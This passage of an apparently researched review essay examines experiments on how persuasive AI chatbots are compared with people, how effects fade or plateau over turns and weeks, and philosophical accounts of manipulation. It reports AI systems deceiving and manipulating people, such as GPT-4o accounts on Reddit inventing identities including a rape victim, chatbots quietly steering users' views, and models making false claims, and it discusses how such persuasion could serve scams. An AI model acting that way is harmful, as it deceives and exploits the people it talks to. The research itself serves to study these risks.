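Slowing the models changed both message length and waiting time, so this comparison can't show which mattered more or, by itself, what the extra text contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues think it contributed facts. Slowing the models cut their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People who talked to the slowed version rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points on each question. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as far. Across all the groups of people and versions of the models, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for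 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, no reliable difference in persuasive effect remained between people and models.

The fit is impressive, but each data point is a whole group, and there were few groups. One comparison also fits the explanation badly. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 more, which implies that they went from roughly three per conversation to between four and five. The slowed models made about 12 and persuaded people no better than the debaters did. When the researchers' regression includes the slowed models, it also shows people as 1.4 points more persuasive than models at the same number of claims, though the difference is just short of statistical significance. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose ones that answered what the other person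 had just written.

Counting only accurate claims gives a weaker fit, with an R² of 0.75, as one would expect if people can't tell true claims from false ones and are swayed by both. The 2025 experiments suggested instead that inaccurate claims added almost nothing. Neither result comes from assigning true and false claims at random. The quiz did assign them at random, and there Claude's false arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points, while its true ones raised it by 12.2. Accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people mostly recognize falsehoods.

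Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so these results don't show that models outperform people by being less honest.

### From opinions to donations

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared human canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6 at asking for charitable donations. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had been the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments, and they instructed it to explain what a donation achieves in practice. After about ten minutes of conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

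In the revised paper, the model outperformed the canvassers by 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, or nearly 15p per person. The first version reported a lead of 10.8 points, with a range of 6.4 to 15.1, so the two results are compatible. In that version, the model raised donations by 17.2 points over a neutral chat and the canvassers raised them by 6.4, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers. That ratio is unreliable because the canvassers' effect could have been anything from zero to 12.8 points, so the difference in pence is the better figure to remember.

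It's unclear why the model did better. Participants rated it higher on all seven ways a fundraiser might win a donation, including six that its instructions didn't mention, and also found it more empathetic and enjoyable. Because it scored higher on everything, the ratings probably reflect a good general impression and do little to identify the cause. The experiment didn't include a slowed-down model, so nobody knows whether throughput matters for donations as it does for opinions.

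Information from a language model may change people's attitudes without making them more likely to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing petitions, and also tested whether information drives both. In the first of its two studies, attitudes shifted most in the conditions where people reported learning most, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. Instructing the model to give facts about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition, compared with other instructions, but made no difference to signing.

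The second study compared eight strategies for getting people to act. Presenting facts about the issue was the least effective, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Leading people through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6 points, and helping them plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. A model free to combine all the approaches did best, at 23.7 points. The differences are modest, and all of these conversations got many more people to sign than a neutral chat did.

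The two kinds of effect also came from different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. This would explain the missing correlation, since winning over sceptics is different from getting sympathisers to act.

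A fraudster needs a payment, and the victim's opinion matters only if it leads to one, so the large literature on attitudes is a poor guide to which models or methods would be most dangerous in a scam. The result about sympathisers is more worrying, because people who answer an investment offer already want to make money, and someone who has spent weeks writing to an online partner already wants to help that partner. If conversations work best on people who are already inclined to act, such victims are easier targets. This extrapolates from signing petitions, which requires only a name and an email address.

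Other results from the first petition study suggest caution about actions that require more money or effort. Conversation made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation behind the petition when they could have switched it to another charity. It raised gifts from their own bonus by only 4.9 points. In a task where people could click a button up to 100 times to raise more money, it added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded.

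The throughput result also matters for fraud, because a scammer posing as a person can't send 300 words within a second of every message without arousing suspicion. When the researchers slowed the models down, people rated them 7.5 points more human-like. An impostor may therefore have to give up the throughput that put the models ahead of the debaters. A slowed model is still about as persuasive as a coached champion, and it can hold many conversations at once.

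### Strangers, typing and paid attention

Two rules in the experiments favoured the models. Human persuaders couldn't copy and paste in the chat window, which kept them from using AI-generated text, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. These rules made the comparison cleaner, but they also slowed people down, which matters a good deal if the models win by producing text faster. A campaign's texting team or a worker in a scam operation can paste prepared paragraphs, so the models' lead over them would probably be smaller.

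Everyone was also talking to a stranger by text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the models' advantage may not hold against people whom the audience already knows and trusts. In speech, a model could not deliver 294 words in a second and still be understood. Human persuaders might also do better face to face, although the researchers point to large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

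The stakes were also small. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts the laboratory result but thinks the donation finding is overstated, because fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real giving. People in the experiment were giving away part of a bonus they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each of their own money.

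Linch estimates that AI persuasion, broadly understood, is somewhere between the level of an average person and that of an average professional, because its visible effects in the world are so limited. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar case from the 2026 US midterm elections. Tadepalli notes that outside a paid study, a canvasser first has to get people to engage. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of them replied.

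These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots are swinging elections, but weaker reasons to doubt that a chatbot can persuade someone who has answered it. Some field evidence suggests that it can. Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich, who ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's real users. They also invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a victim of rape, which no approved laboratory study would allow. The forum's users had asked for arguments, so they too were a willing audience, but fraudsters also work mainly on the few people who reply. A scam run by software could still be profitable at a 1.7% response rate that would make canvassing too expensive.

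### Months later

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, only about 15% of the models' effect on attitudes remained (1.9 of 12.9 percentage points). The human persuaders' effects had also faded heavily. Any remaining lead the models had over people must be small, because so little of their own effect was left.

The fading seems to slow over time. In 2025, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would be left after five months. The two figures come from different models and different participants, and the second survey was not preregistered, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts.

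In the same survey, participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. This would disappoint a charity seeking regular donors or a fraudster hoping to take more from the same victim, but either could start another conversation. All the attitude results here come from a single sitting on each issue. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test repeated conversations, which might sustain or increase the effect.

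## Whether persuasion grows with the length of the conversation

The models that Hackenburg's group tested against human experts shifted opinions by about thirteen points in fifteen minutes. There is surprisingly little evidence that an hour of conversation, or fifteen minutes a day for a month, would shift them further.

Conversations with more turns usually also last longer and contain more claims, and a second session a week later adds time to think or forget. A study that finds more persuasion in longer conversations therefore can't show which of these factors was responsible.

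### The selection problem

Length may cause none of the extra persuasion seen in longer conversations, because people choose how long to talk. In a hypothetical example, a thousand people talk to a chatbot that argues for closing a city centre to cars. Four hundred of them are receptive. The first message moves them by 15 points and later messages have no effect, but they enjoy the discussion and stay for eight turns. The other six hundred move by 2 points and leave after two turns.

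| How the length comes about | Average shift after two turns | Average shift after eight turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People stop when they like | 2 | 15 |
| Researchers assign the length at random | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The first row compares receptive people with unreceptive ones, so eight-turn conversations look more than seven times as persuasive as two-turn ones, even though nothing after the first message had any effect. When researchers assign the conversation length, 40% of each group is receptive, so both groups average 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.2 points.

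Selection can also hide a real effect of length. People who are convinced by the second turn may stop there, while stubborn opponents argue to the end. Long conversations would then look ineffective even if every turn made them more persuasive. Adjusting for age, party or first rating helps only if these predict how receptive someone is, and they probably predict it poorly.

Assigning the chatbot at random doesn't remove the problem. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that a conversation depends on the opening message, how the chatbot chooses its replies, and what the person writes back. Researchers control only the first two, so the length of a conversation depends partly on how the persuasion is going. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants stop anywhere between the second and the tenth turn. Those experiments are excellent evidence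 on whether conversation persuades people, but comparing their short and long conversations would be weak evidence on whether the later turns added to the effect.

Only randomly assigning people to conversations of different lengths can settle whether longer conversations persuade more. Researchers would also need a final rating from everyone, including people who quit early, and would have to count each person in the group they were assigned to. Otherwise, bored members of the eight-turn group would drop out of the results, and the comparison would again be skewed by who chose to stay.

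### Experiments that changed the amount of conversation

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to different numbers of persuasive turns with a chatbot. The closest work is *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which examined why conversations with a chatbot weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Its two experiments included 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued against the theory, and the participant rated their confidence again.

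The researchers removed one possible cause at a time. In the first experiment, they told the model to keep its replies to one group as short as possible while still being persuasive, which roughly halved their length. In the second, they replaced one group's conversation with a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. The reduction in belief persisted in both cases. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

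This is the best evidence against the idea that persuasion needs a long exchange, but it does not rule out a moderate effect of length. The researchers sized the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth. Conspiracy theories are also an unusual topic. Many rest on a few specific factual claims, and there may be little to add once a message has rebutted those, whereas someone arguing for a higher pension age could keep adding reasons.

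The result for single messages seems to conflict with the British experiments, where conversation was about three points more persuasive than a 200-word message. One difference is that Costello and colleagues tailored every message to reasons the person had just written down, while only half of the British readers received a personalised message. When people explain their objections in writing first, they do part of what a conversation would otherwise do.

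Separating the effect of turns from the effect of claims would take at least four groups, in which people talk for 4 or 12 turns and hear 12 or 36 claims in total. If only the number of claims matters, the two groups that hear 36 claims should change their views by the same amount. The throughput experiment came close to testing fewer claims in the same number of turns, but its slowed-down models also kept people waiting. Nobody seems to have varied the number of turns while keeping the number of claims the same.

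### Belief after every turn

Researchers can also avoid the selection problem by having everyone complete the same number of turns and asking for a rating after each one, so that the ratings after turn two and turn four come from the same people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues did this with PersuasionTrace, the platform used in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. GPT-5 argued against whichever side a person leaned towards, in replies of up to 300 characters, and the person rated the statement again after every reply.

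Their analysis of how beliefs move over time uses 84 four-turn conversations, all about the statement "Social media are making people stupid". An algorithm sorted the ratings into two groups with similar paths:

- 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on a 100-point scale.
- 40 people ended about 44 points closer. They moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back and settled.

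The algorithm found two groups because the researchers told it to, and almost any set of people can be divided into those who moved more and those who moved less, so the result doesn't show that there are two types of people. Moore and colleagues note that the grouping depends largely on how much people moved in total. People who began further from GPT-5's position were more likely to be in the second group, perhaps partly because they had more room to move.

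The drift back suggests that extra turns can undo some of the early effect. People may realise that they conceded too much. Some of the drift could also be noise, because a group selected for big jumps will include a few people who overshot by accident, and their next ratings would tend to be lower whatever GPT-5 wrote. Repeated questions may also lead people to stick to an earlier answer. Still, if every turn added about as much as the one before, the ratings should keep rising.

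In a Japanese experiment reported in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 120 people talked one-to-one with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. After five turns, participants reread the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion when they sent each message. Acceptance rose early and then levelled off, with no significant difference between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth.

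Participants gave these ratings from memory, and someone who ended up convinced may remember their views changing more smoothly than they did. With 120 people, the study could also have missed a small continuing rise. But the result fits the early movement in PersuasionTrace, which covered a different topic in a different country.

Another 360 people had the same kind of conversation alongside a second AI agent, which the chatbot was supposedly persuading too. In two of the three groups, this agent said in the third turn that it was convinced, and people's acceptance jumped at that point. In the third group, the agent stayed unconvinced, and acceptance rose most slowly. All of these conversations had five persuasive turns, so how acceptance changed depended heavily on what happened in them.

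Neither of these turn-by-turn analyses goes beyond five turns. Moore and colleagues also ran 106 conversations of two to ten turns about decisions in the participants' own lives, but participants could choose when to stop, and the paper reports only the average shift from start to finish. An opinion that has settled after five short exchanges might move again if the chatbot made a better argument in the twentieth, and neither study shows how often this happens.

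### Simulated people

Simulations can easily run for longer if a second language model takes the person's place. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 played people with invented personalities while other models tried to change their minds. DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored the persuader's success on a nine-point scale. In a six-turn test of five persuaders, the stronger models' scores kept rising throughout, while the weaker models' scores levelled off sooner. The smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments.

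An earlier test, *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), found that persuasion between models was most effective in the first two turns. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models that are now well out of date. Its design also favours early turns. The simulated target rated its agreement from 1 to 5 and the conversation ended at 5, so easily persuaded targets dropped out of the later turns, and a target already at 4 had only one point left to gain. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test of AI agents influencing one another, found that short conversations understated the effect and that it levelled off in longer ones.

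These results look much like the human ones, with early gains followed by a plateau that stronger persuaders reach later. They may not reliably fill the gap in the human data after the fifth turn, because a language model playing a person may change its stated opinion for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person.

Moore and colleagues tested this with a persuader designed to be unconvincing, which only repeated in every turn that the statement was true, or that it was false. They tried it on three kinds of simulated person. The first was an ordinary language model playing the part. The second was the same, but with a description of how the person's beliefs were connected. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities, to keep a separate numerical record of several related beliefs, and a fixed rule updated the record after each message.

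| Simulated person | Extra movement from bare repetition, compared with GPT-5's arguments (points out of 100) | Rank of bare repetition among six persuaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary language model | +7.6 | 2nd |
| Language model with a description of the beliefs | +9.8 | 1st |
| Bayesian network | −6.9 | 6th |

The other five persuaders in the ranking were leading models of spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A program that repeated one sentence beat all five at persuading the second kind of simulated person. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left the ordinary language model's agreement at 3 out of 100, while repetition raised it to 92.

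If repetition alone persuades a simulated person, every extra turn will seem to help, even when the persuader has nothing new to say. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that when smaller models repeated themselves, their conversation quality scores fell, but their persuasion scores did not always fall. Nobody tried the repeating persuader on real people, so the assumption that they would resist it is untested, though such a persuader seems unlikely to outperform GPT-5.

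The Bayesian network simulates people who seem much more human than those simulated by an ordinary language model, but it isn't much better at predicting what real people will come to believe. When a language model judged how human the conversations looked, the network scored 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary language model about 65. The three simulators were almost equally accurate at predicting how particular people's beliefs would end up.

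Han and colleagues' check against real people was also limited. Five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated versions of the same five then talked to it about the same topics. The persuader's scores in the two sets of conversations correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50. The same AI judge scored both sets, so the check shows that the simulated conversations somewhat resembled the real ones, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

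Simulated conversations may misrepresent when persuasion happens. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) applied small classifiers to a language model's internal activity to find where in a conversation persuasion takes place. Signs of persuasion clustered around the middle turns when people talked to each other about giving to charity, but came in the last one or two turns of conversations written by models. People exchange small talk at the start and say goodbye at the end, whereas the simulated conversations went straight to the argument and stopped when it was over. A curve of persuasion by turn from one kind of conversation therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

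### Several sessions over weeks

For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to one of four models once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. The conversations were about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, and each session had ten turns. After each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments.

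The paper presents a dataset for others to analyse and doesn't report how opinions changed from week to week. The data also couldn't show on their own that repetition helps, because everyone had four sessions and nobody talked about an unrelated topic for comparison. Selection is another problem, because only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four sessions, and quality checks reduced that number to 770. People who found the chatbot irritating or unconvincing had good reason to drop out.

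The strongest evidence on weeks of contact comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers built their own chatbot service, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

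- One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A second group had the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- A third group also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would change the result by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The effect showed no sign of building up over time, as the estimates from all seven weekly surveys were between −0.020 and 0.023 standard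 deviations.

The chatbot spent very little of the eight weeks persuading. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences that mentioned it had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. The experiment therefore shows that a long relationship with a chatbot doesn't make a few passing remarks persuasive, but it didn't test the effect of eight weeks of open arguments.

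Even so, people who were expected to have more persuasive conversations were not persuaded more. Velez and colleagues used everyone's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the subject would come up, which avoids the selection problem because the prediction doesn't depend on how people reacted to the persuasion. The third of people for whom the subject was predicted to come up most often had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third for whom it was predicted to come up least. The two groups differed by only about one short conversation, so the comparison could have detected only a strong effect of repetition.

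Each remark may have had a small effect that wore off within days, which would explain why the effect didn't build up. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Among those with an opening in the last seven days, it was 0.059, close to the 0.034 for everyone. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and it again depends on what people chose to talk about.

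Repeated conversations can add only so much persuasion if the effect of each one fades. Suppose a monthly conversation always moves a person by 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains a month later, roughly as in the 2025 experiments. The total shift is 0.4 × 10 + 10 = 14 points after the second conversation, 15.6 after the third and 16.2 after the fourth, and it never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points. More frequent conversations would raise this limit because less would fade between them. The actual total could be lower if people tire of familiar arguments, or higher if a reminder makes the old effect last.

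A direct test would compare a single open conversation with several on the same subject, held at intervals. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) comes fairly close. Participants discussed news items with a chatbot in the first week and again two and four weeks later, for about nine turns each time. The conversations reduced belief in false stories but didn't lastingly improve people's ability to tell true stories from false ones. The benefit was apparently limited to the stories they had discussed. Because each session dealt with particular news items, the study tested whether a skill carries over rather than whether repeated arguments gradually weaken one belief.

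### Claims, fit and trust

Longer conversations could persuade more because the chatbot makes more claims, because its replies fit the person better as it learns about them, or because the person comes to trust it. These explanations imply different relationships between length and persuasion.

The best-supported explanation is that models persuade through the claims they make. *Just the Facts* found that removing evidence and reasoning reduced persuasion far more than removing the back-and-forth. The slowed-down models made two-thirds fewer claims and lost much of their persuasive effect. But a model doesn't need a long conversation to make many claims, since a fast chatbot can make 37 in six turns.

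The number of claims may also explain why opinions level off. In the comparison with human experts, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. If a chatbot makes equally many claims in every turn, going from n turns to n + 1 adds an amount proportional to ln((n + 1)/n), which is 0.69 for the second turn, 0.22 for the fifth and 0.11 for the tenth. The fifth turn would then add about a third as much as the second. Opinions would shift early and then level off even if people did not grow bored or stubborn. This applies a pattern found across groups of persuaders to the turns of one conversation, and no experiment has checked whether it holds there.

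Conversation persuades more than a static message, and the number of claims accounts for only about a third of that gap, so replies tailored to the person probably help explain the rest. Tailoring is a weaker reason to expect the tenth turn to persuade more than the third, because people usually state their main objections early. In *Ψ-Bench*, personalisation scores also stopped rising sooner than persuasion scores. Giving the persuaders a full profile of the simulated person raised their success by 18%, while personal details added only about 5% to the effect on real people in Britain. The profiles were richer than the British survey answers, but a model told to act out a profile will also respond more reliably to arguments that fit it than a person would.

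Of the explanations for why longer conversations might persuade more, growing trust has the least support so far, though it is the one that would make weeks of conversation dangerous. In the study by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the persuasion began. The quiet persuasion had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Eight weeks of even this quiet persuasion made people more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

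Repeated contact doesn't reliably build a bond. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people had seven five-minute chats with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They liked it less over time and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much less capable than current models, and newer results are more mixed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed talking to it less, but they showed more signs of attachment and became more interested in future AI companionship. The trials were not about persuasion, but they suggest that how much people enjoy a chatbot is a poor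 measure of how attached they are to it.

One result suggests that friendly conversation can make later persuasion more effective. Sasaki and Inaba gave some participants five turns of small talk with the second AI agent, about topics like sleep or exercise, before the chatbot began to argue about food. When that agent later said it was convinced, these participants' attitudes shifted 0.43 points more on a five-point scale than those of participants who had met it without small talk. The extra turns contained no arguments about food, so the number of claims can't easily explain the difference. However, the small talk was with a fellow listener rather than the persuader, and the participants' attitudes did not shift significantly more than those of people who had talked to the chatbot alone.

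Almost all of this research concerns opinions that people can judge by the arguments. Trust may matter more when people can't check a claim and have to decide whether to believe the person making it, as with an investment tip from an online friend. The seven-day romance-scam experiment is closer to that situation than any of the studies of political opinion.

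## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Whether a chatbot's influence was legitimate depends on how it persuaded the person and what that did to them, not on the size of the effect. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) illustrate the main kinds of influence with the example of a car dealership manager who wants the sales team to work late in summer. The table includes their examples of an argument, overtime and two threats, and adds a rota and a remark about guilt.

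| What the manager does | Kind of influence |
| --- | --- |
| Points out that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts bring more commission | Rational persuasion |
| Offers overtime pay, which the staff can turn down | An open incentive, which Susser and colleagues also count as persuasion |
| Puts everyone on the late shift unless they opt out | Nudging |
| Threatens to fire anyone who refuses | Coercion |
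| Makes the same threat without having the power to fire anyone | Deception |
| Casually mentions the day a salesman let the team down, then asks him to stay late | Manipulation without deception |

Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and leaves the choice to them. Coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, although they understand what is happening. Deception causes a false belief, in this case about the manager's powers. A nudge, a term coined by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, arranges the options so that people predictably choose differently, without removing any option or changing the economic incentives much.

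The remark about the salesman's lapse is true and contains no threat, yet most people would call it manipulative, and it is hard to explain why. An appeal to feeling isn't enough to make something manipulative, because graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs are not obviously manipulative. Nor is wearing a suit to a job interview, though a suit gives the employer little rational basis for hiring anyone. Both examples, which come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), suggest that influence can be neither rational persuasion nor coercion and still not be manipulation.

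### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision without them knowing, or undermines the assumptions they would normally rely on to notice. Usually this means exploiting a weakness, such as a bias or a lingering sense of guilt. The person then carries out someone else's plan, believing it is their own.

On this view, people can manipulate others with true information. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but has good reason not to drink. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing and can resist. Other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the person will see them. These friends are manipulating the person, even if the person then makes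 the choice they themselves consider better.

A blatant guilt trip is the obvious counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) quotes a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that if she can't resist, her father has coerced her, and if she can, she has simply acted on bad reasons.

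That reply works less well for another of Klenk's examples, taken from Moti Gorin. An employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that she will lose a promotion. The employee takes away none of her options, and she needn't think drinking is a good idea, so she is neither coerced nor persuaded by bad reasons. Hiddenness seems to be a common and important feature of manipulation, but not a necessary one.

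Klenk also objects that on this view, a sales trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it, so whether manipulation took place depends on how alert the victim was. This objection is less damaging, because Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as something that has to succeed, and they can call the failed trick an attempt, which may be just as blameworthy. But Klenk makes a good practical point that if alert people don't count as manipulated, it becomes tempting to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

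### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their decision. Desires should follow what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Noggle defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone away from these ideals.

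This explains the remark at the dealership without relying on secrecy. The salesman's old lapse has nothing to do with whether he should work late, and his guilt makes it seem far more important than it is. Noggle's account also covers misleading uses of the truth. A manipulator can distract people with irrelevant facts, hide the relevant ones among many others, or leave them out. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention how much of the money goes on salaries and other overheads.

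Philosophers disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle (1996) used the influencer's own, so someone who stirs up a fear they believe is justified isn't manipulating anybody. But in Barnhill's example, a father guilt-trips his daughter because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. On Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her, although his sincerity hardly makes the guilt trip less manipulative. By the same reasoning, a fanatic who spreads panic in good faith wouldn't be a manipulator either. Some philosophers use objective ideals instead, but then an honest adviser who gets the facts wrong may count as a manipulator.

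Nagging and peer pressure are also hard for Noggle's theory to explain, because they can wear people down without giving them a false belief or misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) addresses this by counting it as a mistake to give in to pressure against one's own better judgement. The Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists a new paper by Noggle on this theory and one by Shlomo Cohen, who doubts that manipulation is even typically bad.

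### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, a person acts manipulatively if they use some method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether the method reveals any reasons there may be for it. The test is whether they would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk applies this to a meditation app. Its makers are manipulating people if they send reminders only to keep them using the app, but not if they send them because the reminders show people why meditation is worthwhile.

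The account easily classifies open guilt trips and open temptation as manipulation, but it includes far too much else. It counts the job applicant as manipulative, because they would wear the suit whether or not it revealed a reason to hire them. Klenk accepts that a great many commercial dealings and much of what parents do with small children will count as manipulative, and replies that manipulation isn't bad by definition. This is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people mean when they complain of being manipulated.

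For chatbots, the more important problem is that Klenk's definition seems to miss some kinds of manipulation. Its condition concerns only reasons for doing what the influencer wants. Read literally, the definition doesn't seem to cover a salesperson who carefully explains every genuine reason to buy a car but deliberately keeps quiet about its faulty brakes.

### The target's interests

*You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft by Barnhill, starts from Noggle's account of manipulation but argues that it is also too broad. Suppose an adviser tells a president that invading a country would help win the next election, knowing that this will make the president more selfish than anyone should be. Noggle's account would count this as manipulation, even though the adviser has only supplied information. Barnhill concludes that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals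 in ways that typically aren't in their interest, or are unlikely to be in the particular situation. Barnhill's published 2014 definition keeps this condition.

The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits the person being manipulated. In one of Barnhill's cases, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. The nurse has manipulated him even though he benefits, because letting flattery decide one's medical treatment is usually a bad idea. Context matters too. Baking cookies before a house viewing is manipulative because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house, but a bakery does nothing wrong by letting the smell drift into the street, since it is a good reason to buy a cookie.

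Greed is a problem for this account. A dealer might keep describing a fortune to a man until the man cheats his business partner to get it, and gets away with it. The dealer has influenced him much as the nurse influenced the patient, but becoming more selfish typically serves a person's own interests. Barnhill could reply that an emotion people can't control usually harms them, as the draft says of uncontrolled malice. That would cover an obsessed man but not a coolly greedy one, so the account would still have the odd implication that nobody can manipulate a cool-headed person into being more selfish.

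Perhaps no definition fits every case. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both think manipulation is a loose family of features, none of them necessary. This may not matter much for judging a chatbot, because each of the four accounts describes a separate complaint that is serious whether or not it defines manipulation: that someone concealed the influence, that it distorted the person's thinking, that nobody cared whether the person had good reasons, and that it tended to work against the person.

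### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a paper led by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes two ways influence can harm people. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide, caused by the method of influence. Outcome harm is harm that results from the new belief or action.

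Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder. Manipulation, on their view, always does process harm, even when the result is good, as with the nurse's patient. They also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, since people make worse decisions when someone exploits their biases. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives another reason to expect this: a manipulator replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of an outsider who probably lacks important information.

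Many philosophers would agree that manipulation always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The interrogator may be right to do so, but getting the answer honestly would still have been better. Cohen disagrees, partly because he uses the word "manipulation" more broadly. He includes the small insincerities people use to smooth over awkward moments, which few people would call harmful.

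El-Sayed and colleagues sort chatbot persuasion into six mechanisms and rank them by their risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
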